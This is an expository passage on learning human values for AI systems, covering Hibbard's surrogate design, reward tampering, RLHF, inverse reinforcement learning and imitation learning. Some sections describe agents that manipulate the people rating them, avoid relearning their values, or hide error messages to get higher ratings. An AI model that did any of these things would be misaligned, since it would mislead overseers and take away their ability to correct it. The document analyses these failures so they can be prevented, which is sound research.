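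In Hibbard's book, each surrogate talks to one person and never to another surrogate, so none builds a model of society. He contrasts this with an imagined company, Omniscience, whose central server talks to everyone and learns to predict which ideas will spread. A real company that trains one chatbot on its conversations with millions of users would be much closer to Omniscience.

In the 2012 paper, Hibbard assumes that the surrogates are safe but doesn't explain how to make them so. Part of the original problem therefore remains, because somebody has to build safe human-level systems before anyone has learned the values that would make powerful ones safe. This problem is still unsolved, though it is smaller, since a system with human abilities that knows only one person can do less damage than a superintelligence. The observer also has to watch people's lives in detail, which Hibbard admits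 is very intrusive. He suggests that people might consent to it in return for having their values counted.

### What Proposition 2 proves

Almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to protect itself and gather resources. Hibbard calls such steps unintended instrumental actions. In Proposition 2, he states that the observing agent takes none of them and does nothing but report $\lambda(h_0)$ accurately.

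The proof is that the agent maximises only $P(h_0 \mid q)\,\rho(q)$, which depends on the history and the program. The history is over before the agent reports, so no report can change it, and the agent can't raise its score by reporting a different program. The agent also doesn't predict the effects of its report, even if the history contains enough information to work out what people plan to do with the model.

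This is sound for the agent as defined, but "accurately" means only that the agent reports the program with the highest score, and that program could still be wrong about what people value. Hibbard's book shows that the most probable program may not be the true one. A partly random world can produce an unlikely history that favours a false program, and in some cases the false program remains more probable however long the history grows. Even a program that predicts every reply Ruth has given may be wrong about how she would rate a life she has never seen.

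The proposition is also about a mathematical function. A real observer would be a computer running an approximate search, and the proof doesn't cover what that computer might do.

### How the acting agent scores a future

The acting agent is a planner. It uses the observer's model to predict what each action would lead to, and chooses the action with the highest expected total of future scores:

$$v(h) = u(h) + \gamma \max_{a} v(ha), \qquad v(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v(hao).$$

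The situation after history $h$ has score $u(h)$, and $v(h)$ is that score plus the scores expected to follow. The history $ha$ is $h$ with one more action $a$, and $hao$ also includes the observation $o$ that comes back. The model's probability for that observation is $\rho(o \mid ha)$. The discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later scores count a little less.

$u$ contains all of the agent's values, and Hibbard obtains it by asking the modelled people. The agent runs two copies of the model. In one, Ruth is as she was when the observer finished, and in the other a possible future has played out. The agent links the copies so that the modelled Ruth can see and hear that future, then asks her to rate it from 0 to 1. A modelled person can rate all the futures a planner considers, which real people could never do, and can rate them one at a time without having to state a general principle.

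Her answer varies from run to run because the model is partly random, so the agent takes an average:

$$u_d = \frac{\sum_{z''} P(z'' \mid z_0)\, w(z'')}{\sum_{z''} P(z'' \mid z_0)}.$$

Here $d$ is the person, $z_0$ is one possible history of the model's internal states before she starts exploring the future, $z''$ is a continuation in which she explores it and replies, and $w(z'')$ is her reply. The agent also averages over the $z_0$ that fit the record. Say the modelled Ruth rates a year of evening calls 0.8 in 60% of runs and 0.3 in 30%, and gives no answer within the time limit in the other 10%. Her average rating over the runs in which she answers is $(0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.3)/0.9$, or about 0.63.

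The score depends on the modelled state of the world, not directly on the agent's sensor readings, so the agent gains nothing by faking those readings. Hibbard (2011) had already worked out this part of the design in *Model-based Utility Functions*, in response to other researchers' argument that agents rewarded for their observations would choose to fake them.

### What the three safeguards block

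If the people of the future rate the future, the agent can raise its score by changing them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains that an agent that tampers with its own reward could get the maximum at every time step, forever, even when it can't satisfy anyone's request. To remove the incentive to change people, Hibbard has them rate every future with the values they had at the start. Suppose Ruth would now rate a life of dawn meetings 0.2, and a campaign of persuasion would bring her to rate it 0.9. The agent would gain 0.7 by persuading her if it used her future ratings, but nothing if it used her starting ratings. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) credits several researchers, including Hibbard, with the idea of judging simulated futures by the current or initial reward function, and calls the idea elegant.

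Hibbard also fixes the list of people whose ratings count, so that an agent can't raise the average by creating people who give high ratings. Otherwise, an agent serving ten people who rate their future 0.5 could raise the average to 0.95 by creating ninety more who rate everything 1. In his book, people who die stay on the list and count as 0, so their deaths can't raise the average. The drawback is that children born after the designers close the list have no ratings of their own.

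The remaining safeguard is a concave function $f$, which always rises but rises more slowly at higher ratings:

$$u_0 = \frac{1}{|D_0|} \sum_{d \in D_0} f(u_d),$$

where $D_0$ is the list and $|D_0|$ the number of people on it. Hibbard doesn't specify $f$, but $f(x) = \ln(1+x)$ has the right shape. It turns ratings of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.64 and 0.10, which average about 0.37, while two ratings of 0.5 average about 0.41. The plain averages are equal, so the function makes the agent prefer the even outcome and discourages plans that please some people by neglecting others.

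Hibbard justifies this with the work of the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities should benefit the worst-off. Hibbard decided against counting only the lowest rating, partly because a single inconsolable person could leave the agent with no way to improve its score.

The function protects individuals less than it seems to. Suppose 1,000 people all rate their lives 0.5, and a plan would cut one person's rating to 0 and raise everyone else's by 0.001. With $\ln(1+x)$, her loss is 0.41 and the others' gains add up to 0.67, so the agent carries out the plan. A steeper function could make the agent reject this plan, but under any function that meets Hibbard's conditions, the agent will sacrifice her if enough people gain. She would be safer if the others cared about her and rated the plan lower for that reason. Hibbard accepts that his method, like democracy, depends on trusting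 people.

Hibbard doesn't prove that the acting agent avoids all unintended behaviour, but he argues that none of its unintended instrumental actions would cause human extinction, because every sane person rates extinction close to 0. This doesn't follow even if the ratings are right, because the agent maximises an expected score and will accept a risk of extinction if the gain is large enough. For example, a plan that has a 1% chance of extinction and otherwise leads to a future rated 0.7 has an expected rating of 0.693, so the agent would prefer it to a safe plan rated 0.6. People could prevent this only by rating every future in which humanity survives nearly the same, and then the agent would barely distinguish a good life from a miserable one.

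### Ratings from people in a model

A modelled person's rating is still a value proxy. Both Ruth's answers and the model's predictions of them contain errors, and a planner that compares so many futures is likely to find some of those errors.

Hibbard concedes that the modelled person sees a future without living it. Each visit is also short. The agent scores every step of a future, so visitors may notice a problem later that they missed earlier, but a harm they never notice doesn't lower the score. The planner will therefore tend to favour futures that make a good impression on visitors.

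When the record ends also matters. If the observer stops at half past five on a Friday, every future is rated by Ruth as she was then, tired and willing to accept anything. In his book, Hibbard expects averaging over many people to filter out such inconsistencies. That would work if the inconsistencies were independent, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that most people share.

### Why the starting values can't stay

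The starting values may be mistaken, and they may already reflect the surrogates' influence. Hibbard also does not want to keep them forever, and asks whether anyone would want today's world governed by the prejudices of past centuries. In his design, the acting agent periodically relearns people's values, which gives it a reason to interfere with what it will learn.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows how this can happen. His agent thinks it equally likely that baking cakes is good and that causing deaths is good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right. Because its present values are split evenly, it values one cake at 0.5 and three deaths at 1.5. If it asks, it expects an equal chance of doing either, which is worth 1 on average by its present values. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths and gets 1.5,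 so it chooses not to ask. The error is to judge later actions by present values while expecting to hold different values by then.

Armstrong's remedy is to constrain how the agent learns. Given any fact, no action may change, on average, the probability the agent assigns to any set of values. An answer can still change these probabilities, but the agent gains nothing by avoiding the question or influencing the answer.

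An agent that rates futures by people's starting values, and knows it will relearn them, is in much the same position as Armstrong's agent. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes agents that take account of future changes to their reward function from agents that ignore them. The first kind has a reason to preserve its present reward function. Hibbard's 2012 planner is the second kind, because the formula for $v(h)$ assumes that later actions will be the best by present scores. But a capable system could learn from its own history that this assumption is false. Hibbard accepts in his book that an agent might act to remove the updates from its own definition.

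Hibbard (2015) proposes a repair in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*. The agent uses people's latest values, but it also compares how people would rate the same events using their values from before an action and their values from after it. If the rating rises from 0.5 to 0.6, people have become easier to please, and the strictest version of the rule gives the action a value of 0. A looser version uses the average change over time, so it can allow a brief rise.

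The comparison can't show what caused the change. If Ruth no longer minds mornings because her youngest child left school that week, the agent would still score its own harmless action as 0. Teaching someone to enjoy opera would also fail the test. Because the rule scores only past actions, the agent has to generalise correctly to new ones. Hibbard found it hard to imagine a proof that it would, and suggested estimating the probability instead. In his book, he lists eight parts of the full design and warns that a proposal this complex is likely to contain errors.

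### Hibbard's comparison with Russell

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) sets out three principles for beneficial machines. A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) matched his own design to each principle. His acting agent maximises modelled people's ratings, the observing agent has no information about preferences until it has learned a model, and it learns that model from interactions with people. He took the agreement as some vindication for a paper that he said people had largely forgotten.

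Hibbard's design closely matches Russell's ideas on the objective and the source of information, but less closely on uncertainty. Russell wants the machine to stay unsure while it acts, so that it has a reason to accept correction, whereas Hibbard's observer passes on only the most probable program. Suppose a program that explains Ruth's refusals by the school run has a probability of 51%, and one that explains them by a dislike of mornings has 49%. The acting agent would avoid evening calls as if the school run were certain. A single program can keep both explanations open by including a random choice between them, but Hibbard's method doesn't guarantee that the most probable program will do this. His book also gives a formula that adds up the predictions of all programs, weighted by their probabilities, but a computer could only approximate it.

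Hibbard agrees with Russell that nobody should use AI to engineer people's preferences, but he leaves open how people today would rate a future in which their values had changed. The starting-values safeguard doesn't settle this, because the agent would still have a reason to change people if their present selves liked the result. Hibbard also admits that the 2012 paper's agent isn't practically computable, and he calls the concave function "a hack", though he saw no good theoretical alternative. He regrets not citing the research on inverse reinforcement learning.

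## Inferring what people value from what they choose

Hibbard regretted leaving out the research on a narrower question than his, which is what reward would explain a person's actions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) posed this question as the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

A developer can also show people two options and ask which they prefer. The developer infers values from the answers in the same way, by assuming a rule for how values lead to choices and then searching for the values that, under that rule, would have led to the choices in the interaction record.

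### Running a choice rule backwards

Ng and Russell worked with optimal behaviour. That is too strict for a real office, because one careless click by Ruth would rule out the values she actually has. Researchers therefore often assume that people are *noisily rational*, or Boltzmann-rational, which means that they choose better options more often but not always. The probability of an option is proportional to $\exp(\beta r)$:

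$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta r(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta r(b)}}.$$

Here $r(a)$ is the reward of option $a$, the sum runs over all the options, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better ones. Suppose a meeting at nine is worth 0 to Ruth, one at eleven is worth 1, and one at three is worth 2. With $\beta = 1$ she picks them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. With $\beta = 3$ she picks three o'clock 95% of the time, and with $\beta = 0$ she picks at random.

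To run the rule backwards, the developer divides one probability by another, and the sum cancels:

$$r(a) - r(b) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}.$$

The record gives the gap between two rewards but not their absolute size, since adding 10 to every option's reward would leave Ruth's choices unchanged. It also doesn't separate the gap from $\beta$. If Ruth has a strong preference but clicks carelessly, her log looks the same as if she had a weak preference and clicked carefully.

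Many choices affect what a person can do later. For these, researchers replace $r(a)$ with $Q(s,a)$, which is the reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ plus the reward she can expect afterwards if she continues to choose well. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the then most popular version, which assumes that a person maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour.

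With only two options, the noisily rational rule becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn paired comparisons into scores:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(a) - r(b))}}.$$

Chess ratings work in much the same way, because the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of each player's chance of winning.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

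In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used this model to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise and hard to describe in code. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the method. The robot starts by moving at random. A person watches two clips of it, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one or calls it a tie. A neural network, the reward model, assigns a reward to each moment of a clip, and the clip's score is the sum. The researchers adjust the network to minimise

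$$-\sum \ln \hat{P}(\text{the clip the person chose}),$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the Bradley–Terry probability with $\beta = 1$. A tie counts half for each clip. Meanwhile the robot trains to earn a high predicted reward, which produces new clips for the person to compare.

The plain formula implies that people almost never make a mistake when one clip is far better. Christiano and colleagues thought that unrealistic, so they assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which means the person picks even an overwhelmingly better clip only 95% of the time. They also trained several reward models and asked about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, although this made some tasks harder to learn.

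Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. When the researchers instead spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, the backflip was less elegant. Developers later used learning from comparisons, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train chatbots such as ChatGPT.

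Inferring what people value from their choices works well for a backflip because a viewer can see nearly everything that matters and has little reason to prefer a bad one. With many chatbot answers, people can't see some of what matters and have more reason to prefer a bad answer.

### The flattering answer

Suppose a chatbot gives two replies to someone's business plan. One praises the plan, and the other points out that the money will run out in March. If 70% of users choose the praise, the fitted reward gap with $\beta = 1$ is

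$$\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85.$$

A reward model fitted to these choices rates the flattering answer 0.85 higher, and a successor trained on that reward model learns to flatter. But users may also be drawn to pleasant answers regardless of how well the answers serve them. If $b$ is the strength of that pull,

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{flattering})}{P(\text{frank})} = r_{\text{flattering}} - r_{\text{frank}} + b.$$

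Suppose the frank answer is better by 0.5 and $b$ is 1.35. The right-hand side is $-0.5 + 1.35 = 0.85$, so 70% of users still choose the praise. The same data fit whether flattery is better or worse than frankness, and collecting more comparisons would only make the estimate of 0.85 more precise.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a general version of this, in which people may favour some answers by default and pay more attention to some comparisons than to others. Any rewards a developer proposes will fit the choices exactly under some set of defaults, so a larger reward model can't determine which rewards are correct.

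One response is to trust some comparisons less. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) gives each comparison its own $\beta$, set lower where a bias is likely to have affected the answer. This reduces the damage, but it can't turn the flattery data into evidence for the frank answer, because if the frank answer is better, the model predicts for any positive $\beta$ that most users will choose it. Lowering $\beta$ amounts to ignoring the comparison and hoping that others are more informative.

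The developer could instead measure the bias where the values are already known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a tennis server whose reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Since this reward is known, researchers can infer the server's beliefs from his choices. The chatbot's developer could collect pairs of answers, one pleasant and one blunt, that experts consider equally useful. If users choose the pleasant answer 79% of the time, the bias is $\ln(0.79/0.21)$, or about 1.3. Subtracting it reverses the ranking of the two replies to the business plan. The correction works only if the bias is equally strong in both sets of questions.

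A developer can also get this evidence by changing what users see. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) argues that a biased user in one environment can look exactly like an unbiased user in another with differently scaled rewards, so an observer has to intervene to tell them apart. For example, a developer could rewrite the frank answer in a warm tone and keep its content. If tone caused all of the bias, the frank answer's share should rise from 30% to about 62%, as a true advantage of 0.5 predicts.

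### Many rewards behind the same choices

Even if people had no biases, their choices would not fully determine their reward function. Ng and Russell set out to describe all the reward functions under which a given behaviour is optimal, and there are always many. One of them assigns zero reward to everything, which makes every action equally good.

Noisily rational choices carry more information, since they also show how often a person takes the second-best option. But *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that they still fix the reward only up to what researchers call *potential shaping*. This means adding a term to the reward that depends on where each step starts and ends:

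$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after the action, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, and $\Phi$ can be any function of the situation. Over a whole course of action, the added terms cancel except for an amount that depends only on the starting situation, so the ranking of plans doesn't change.

Suppose Ruth prepares slides on Monday and signs a contract on Tuesday. One reward function gives her 10 points for signing. Another gives her 10 for making the slides, 0 for signing, and −10 for deciding not to sign once the slides are ready. Ignoring the discount, both total 10 if she makes the slides and signs, and 0 for anything else she might do, so nobody could tell them apart using logs from this office. At the Singapore branch, slides never lead to contracts, so the choice of whether to sign never comes up, and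 a successor with the second reward function would make slides all day without ever losing the 10 points.

The second reward function treats a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) argues that standard methods tend to produce this mistake. People choose partly on what they expect to follow, as when someone buys a car because they expect it to age well. A method that attributes the whole choice to immediate reward will value, as ends, the steps that used to lead to good things. The paper shows that this can cause severe misalignment even when people's choices are sensible.

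Observing people in more kinds of situations can help separate their goals from the means they use to reach them. If Ruth stops making slides in Singapore, she didn't value them for their own sake. An observer who saw a person act in every possible environment could in principle remove this ambiguity, but only if the person always acted optimally.

### Separating values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$ that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all her reasoning, including her biases and errors. An observer sees only her policy, $\pi = p(R)$. The paper shows that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

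Some of the explanations are absurd. Ruth might value nothing and happen to click as she does. She might value each click for its own sake and plan perfectly. Or she might hate every click and choose the worst option every time. Scientists usually deal with absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether that works here, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation.

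Preferring simpler explanations doesn't work, because all three explanations are short. Any explanation of Ruth's behaviour has to contain enough information to generate that behaviour. Each absurd explanation can be built from the behaviour with a few extra lines of code, such as "set the reward to zero", so none is much longer than the shortest explanation possible. And if the true explanation is $(p, R)$, a programmer can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back. The new pair produces exactly the same clicks and is about as short, so simplicity doesn't distinguish Ruth's values from their opposites.

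This much is proven, provided that the programming language can express these operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is *more* complex than the absurd ones, because it would need so much detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to include the size of each effect. The conjecture is plausible, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because a successor that can't tell Ruth's values from their opposites already has a serious problem.

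Hibbard's observing agent also favours short programs, but he avoids this problem by asking the modelled people for ratings instead of inferring a reward from their behaviour. He still has to assume that their answers express their values.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people infer one another's values all the time and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, and want researchers to find a small set from which a machine could infer the rest. A developer might assume, for example, that when Ruth accepts a slot and cancels it ten seconds later, the acceptance was the mistake. That seems right, but the developer couldn't establish it from the log.

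A system could try to learn people's biases instead of assuming them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tried this by training a neural network to imitate the way a person plans. Using the learned planner could give better inferences about the reward than wrongly assuming what the person's bias is. But a neural network is only an approximate planner, and the loss from the approximation was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. The paper recommends combining learning with what psychologists already know about human biases.

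A known bias can even help an observer infer what someone values. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person stands near a hole and can risk falling in to reach one of two rewards. A rational person walks away whatever the rewards are worth, so an observer learns nothing about their value to her. An optimist takes the chance and heads for the reward she values more, so the observer can learn which one she prefers, as long as the observer knows she is an optimist.

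### When the assumed rule is slightly wrong

No developer will ever have an exact account of how people choose, so it matters how much an error affects the inferred values. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors the usual rules tolerate. The rule that people choose optimally tolerates none. Noisy rationality is much more robust. A wrong $\beta$ scales every gap between the inferred values by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. The inference also still finds the best action if the person is noisy in some other way, as long as she takes the best action most often and every other action sometimes.

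This condition separates harmless noise from harmful bias. Ruth can choose erratically without misleading anyone about her favourite slot, but the business-plan users don't meet the condition, because more of them choose the worse answer than the better one.

Two other settings, the discount on later rewards and the assumptions about what each action leads to, turned out to be more sensitive to error. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that even an arbitrarily small error in either setting can make the inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one. In their first paper, they had presumed that nearly correct settings would give nearly correct results.

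A small error about how much a person discounts the future can lead a successor to make choices she would reject. Suppose Ruth can put off a task, gaining 900 points this week and losing 1,000 next week. If she counts next week's points at 0.90 of their value, the deal is worth $900 - 0.90 \times 1000 = 0$, and she is indifferent. A developer who thinks her discount is 0.91 could explain her indifference by inferring a gain of 910 and a loss of 1,000. A successor that learns these figures but plans with her real discount will value the deal at $910 - 900 = 10$ points. It will then accept the deal even if that means sacrificing smaller things she cares about, such as avoiding a dawn meeting, which is worth one point to her.

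The trouble comes from deals whose large gains and losses nearly cancel. Skalse and Abate's theorems cover every conceivable reward function, including many made up mostly of such deals, though Ruth's values may contain few of these deals. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out unrealistic reward functions might remove the worst cases, but the developer would have to be sure not to rule out the true one. So the theorems show that a nearly correct rule can't guarantee a good inference, but they don't show that inferences usually go badly wrong.

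Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed behaviour can matter. Suppose Ruth picks nine over eleven 50.5% of the time, but a limited log shows 49.5%. The developer will infer the opposite preference. If she hardly minds either way, this does her little harm. But her log would look the same if she cared a lot and usually clicked without reading. They recommend inspecting learned rewards before using them, adding other kinds of evidence, and training policies in ways that allow for mistakes in the reward.

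People who are new to a system are also harder to learn from because they are still learning what they can get from it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer who assumes only that the person's choices will, over time, do about as well as the best choices she could have made. The observer can then learn her favourite option in each situation, but generally not how the other options compare. A stronger assumption, such as noisy rationality, lets the observer limit the error in its estimate of the whole reward function, especially for situations she has often been in. The paper acknowledges that noisy rationality is unrealistic, since it requires her to know exactly how good each option is.

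### Several people in one record

So far the record has covered one person, or users who are all alike, but a company's record usually combines many people who want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who answered or the time of day. Even Ruth's log has hidden context if it leaves out how tired she was.

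Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Students from low-income families need to hear about the Pell Grant, a form of US government aid, while richer students would rather read about something else. Suppose 80% of users are rich and lose 1 point each when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points each. Mentioning it is worth $0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 20 = 3.2$ points per user on average. But 80% of users choose the answer without it, so a model fitted to their choices scores that answer higher by $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4. This happens because each comparison shows which answer a student prefers but not how strongly.

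Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the developer compares all pairs of options equally often, the fitted reward ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average share of people who prefer an option to each of the others. Voting theorists have long known that Borda count gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. The winner can also depend on which other options are available, which matters when one AI system supplies the options for training the next.

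Suppose 60% of users prefer a short answer and 40% prefer a long one, so the short answer wins a direct comparison. The first system then adds a second long answer that everyone thinks is slightly worse than the original. The short answer beats each long one 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. The original long answer beats the short one 40% of the time and the second long one every time, so its average is 70%. The successor therefore learns that the original long answer is best, although no one's preferences have changed.

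Hidden context does less harm when each option's value varies around its true average by the same kind of random amount, because the fitted reward still ranks the options correctly. In general, though, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons alone. A developer could record the missing context, such as family income, or ask people how much they value each option. Fitting numerical ratings recovers the average, but it gives extra influence to people with extreme views.

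They propose having the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. They tested this on comparisons in which some people had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful, without telling the reward model which question each person had answered. They then gave reward models prompts designed to trick a chatbot into producing something harmful, each with one safe and one harmful reply. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply for 25% of the prompts. A model that predicted a range, and judged each reply by the bottom of that range, did so for 13%. It recognised helpful answers to ordinary questions with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

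The improvement came from judging by the worst case. When the same model used its average score, its result was 32%, worse than the ordinary model's. This approach makes sense when disagreement signals danger. It is less clearly useful for the Pell Grant, since the comparisons did not record how much the poorer students stood to lose.

### When people see only part of what the system did

Everyone in the examples above knew what they were choosing between. But a person who judges an AI agent's work often sees only a report of it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume that such an evaluator is noisily rational about what she *believes* happened. After seeing evidence $o$, she gives the work the value

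$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\,G(s),$$

where $G(s)$ is the true value of a sequence of events $s$, and $B(s \mid o)$ is how likely she thinks that sequence is. Standard training treats her judgement as if it were about $s$ itself, so it rewards whatever looks good to her.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide any error messages. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 5, a visible error −4, a hidden error −6, and not trying 0. Trying openly is worth 0.5 on average, and trying with errors hidden is worth −0.5. But the log is blank both when a failure is hidden and when the agent doesn't try. If the evaluator thinks a blank log has only a 10% chance of concealing a failure, she values a blank log at −0.6. Hiding errors then appears to be worth $(5 - 0.6)/2 = 2.2$, and the agent learns to hide them. If she thought the chance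 was 90%, hiding errors would appear to be worth −0.2, and the agent would do better to try openly.

Lang and colleagues use the term *deceptive inflation* for when an agent gets higher ratings by making its work look better than it is. Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem, *overjustification*, in which the agent sacrifices real value to prove that it did well. They compare it to a doctoral student who uses an hour's meeting to describe last week's work in detail and leaves no time to plan the next steps. They prove that a policy that looks best without being best must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, provided that what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened.

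OpenAI reported that in the 2017 experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

If the evaluator can't see more, the developer can try to model what she believes. Lang and colleagues tested this on four simulated cases in which standard training chose the wrong action and the developer knew the evaluator's beliefs exactly. Modeling her beliefs led to the best action in three cases, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent went on hiding errors. A successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent was ready to hide a failure, so her choices reveal only the average value of those two kinds of success.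 They are therefore perfectly consistent with a reward function that gives a huge bonus for succeeding while ready to hide errors.

Where the choices leave no ambiguity of this kind, a small error in the assumed beliefs leads to only a small error in the inferred values. Finding out what people believe is harder, since nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a complicated job. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what people expect about the features they care about. They also suggest letting people question the system about what it did, which requires a reliable way to find out what the system knows. Another of their suggestions is to combine many quick judgements with a few slower ones in which the evaluator sees everything. Ruth, for example, could read all of her assistant's correspondence for one week in ten and judge the other nine weeks from her calendar.

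## Copying behaviour compared with inferring a reward

A developer who doubts that anyone can recover Ruth's values from her choices could instead train the successor to copy the behaviour in the log. Copying requires no theory of how people choose, but the successor has to stay in situations the log covers, and its own mistakes can lead it into situations the log doesn't cover.

### How a copy's mistakes add up

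The simplest kind of imitation learning is *behavioural cloning*. It treats each situation in the record as a question and the recorded action as the right answer. The developer looks for the policy

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_E}\big[-\ln \pi(a_E \mid s)\big],$$

where the expert $E$ is whoever the successor copies, $d_E$ is the range of situations the expert gets into, and $a_E$ is what the expert did in situation $s$. For a language model, $s$ is the text so far and $a_E$ is the next word or part of a word. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning.

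The average covers the expert's situations, but the successor has to act in its own. Say it arranges 100 meetings for Ruth one after another. If it double-books her on Monday, Tuesday's calendar looks like nothing in the log, so another mistake becomes more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get, using an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell. If the copy errs in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the expert's situations, and each of $T$ steps costs between 0 and 1, then

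$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + T^2\varepsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the extra cost can be as high as $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$, which means that every meeting is wrong.

A copy that matches the expert in 99 of the 100 situations in the log can still get all 100 meetings wrong, if it always gets the first one wrong and never recovers. If it instead has a 1% chance of going wrong at each meeting and still never recovers, it gets about 37 meetings wrong on average.

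Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The developer first trains a copy in the usual way and lets it act. The expert then says what she would have done in each situation the copy reached. The developer adds those answers to the data, trains a new copy on everything collected so far, and repeats the process. The extra cost is then roughly

$$u\,T\varepsilon,$$

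where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If a wrong meeting costs only itself, $u = 1$ and the extra cost is $100 \times 0.01 = 1$. If putting it right takes ten meetings, the extra cost is 10. If nobody can put it right, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is back at 100. Here $\varepsilon$ is also the error rate in situations the copies reach, which may be harder to keep at 1%.

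An ordinary interaction record can't replace this procedure, because Ruth's edits correct the first system's mistakes and the successor will make different ones. To follow the procedure, she would have to keep answering questions about calendars that the successor had already spoiled.

For years, researchers took the $T^2$ bound as a standard argument against cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the argument is weaker than it looked. The older analysis counts mistakes at single steps. Minimising the logarithm in the formula above fits the probability of the expert's whole sequence of actions, which allows a better guarantee. With $n$ recorded sequences and $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, and ignoring constants, the extra cost is at most about

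$$\frac{T\,\ln|\Pi|}{n} \quad\text{instead of}\quad \frac{T^2\,\ln|\Pi|}{n}.$$

If $\ln|\Pi|/n$ is 0.01, that is 1 instead of 100 over 100 steps, without asking the expert for any corrections.

The better guarantee requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, a single policy for every step, and a set of candidate policies that includes the expert's own. Ruth fails the first condition whenever she is tired. She may also fail the last, because no policy that reads only the log can match her if the log leaves out the school run. Foster and colleagues prove that for experts who vary, growth with $T^2$ is sometimes unavoidable. They also think corrections probably help in practice, for reasons current theory is too coarse to capture.

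### Copying the wrong cue

A system that learns by copying people can perform worse when it has more information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on the driver's view, including the dashboard, can predict braking almost perfectly from the light alone. When that network drives, it brakes only if the light is already on, so it doesn't brake for pedestrians. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians.

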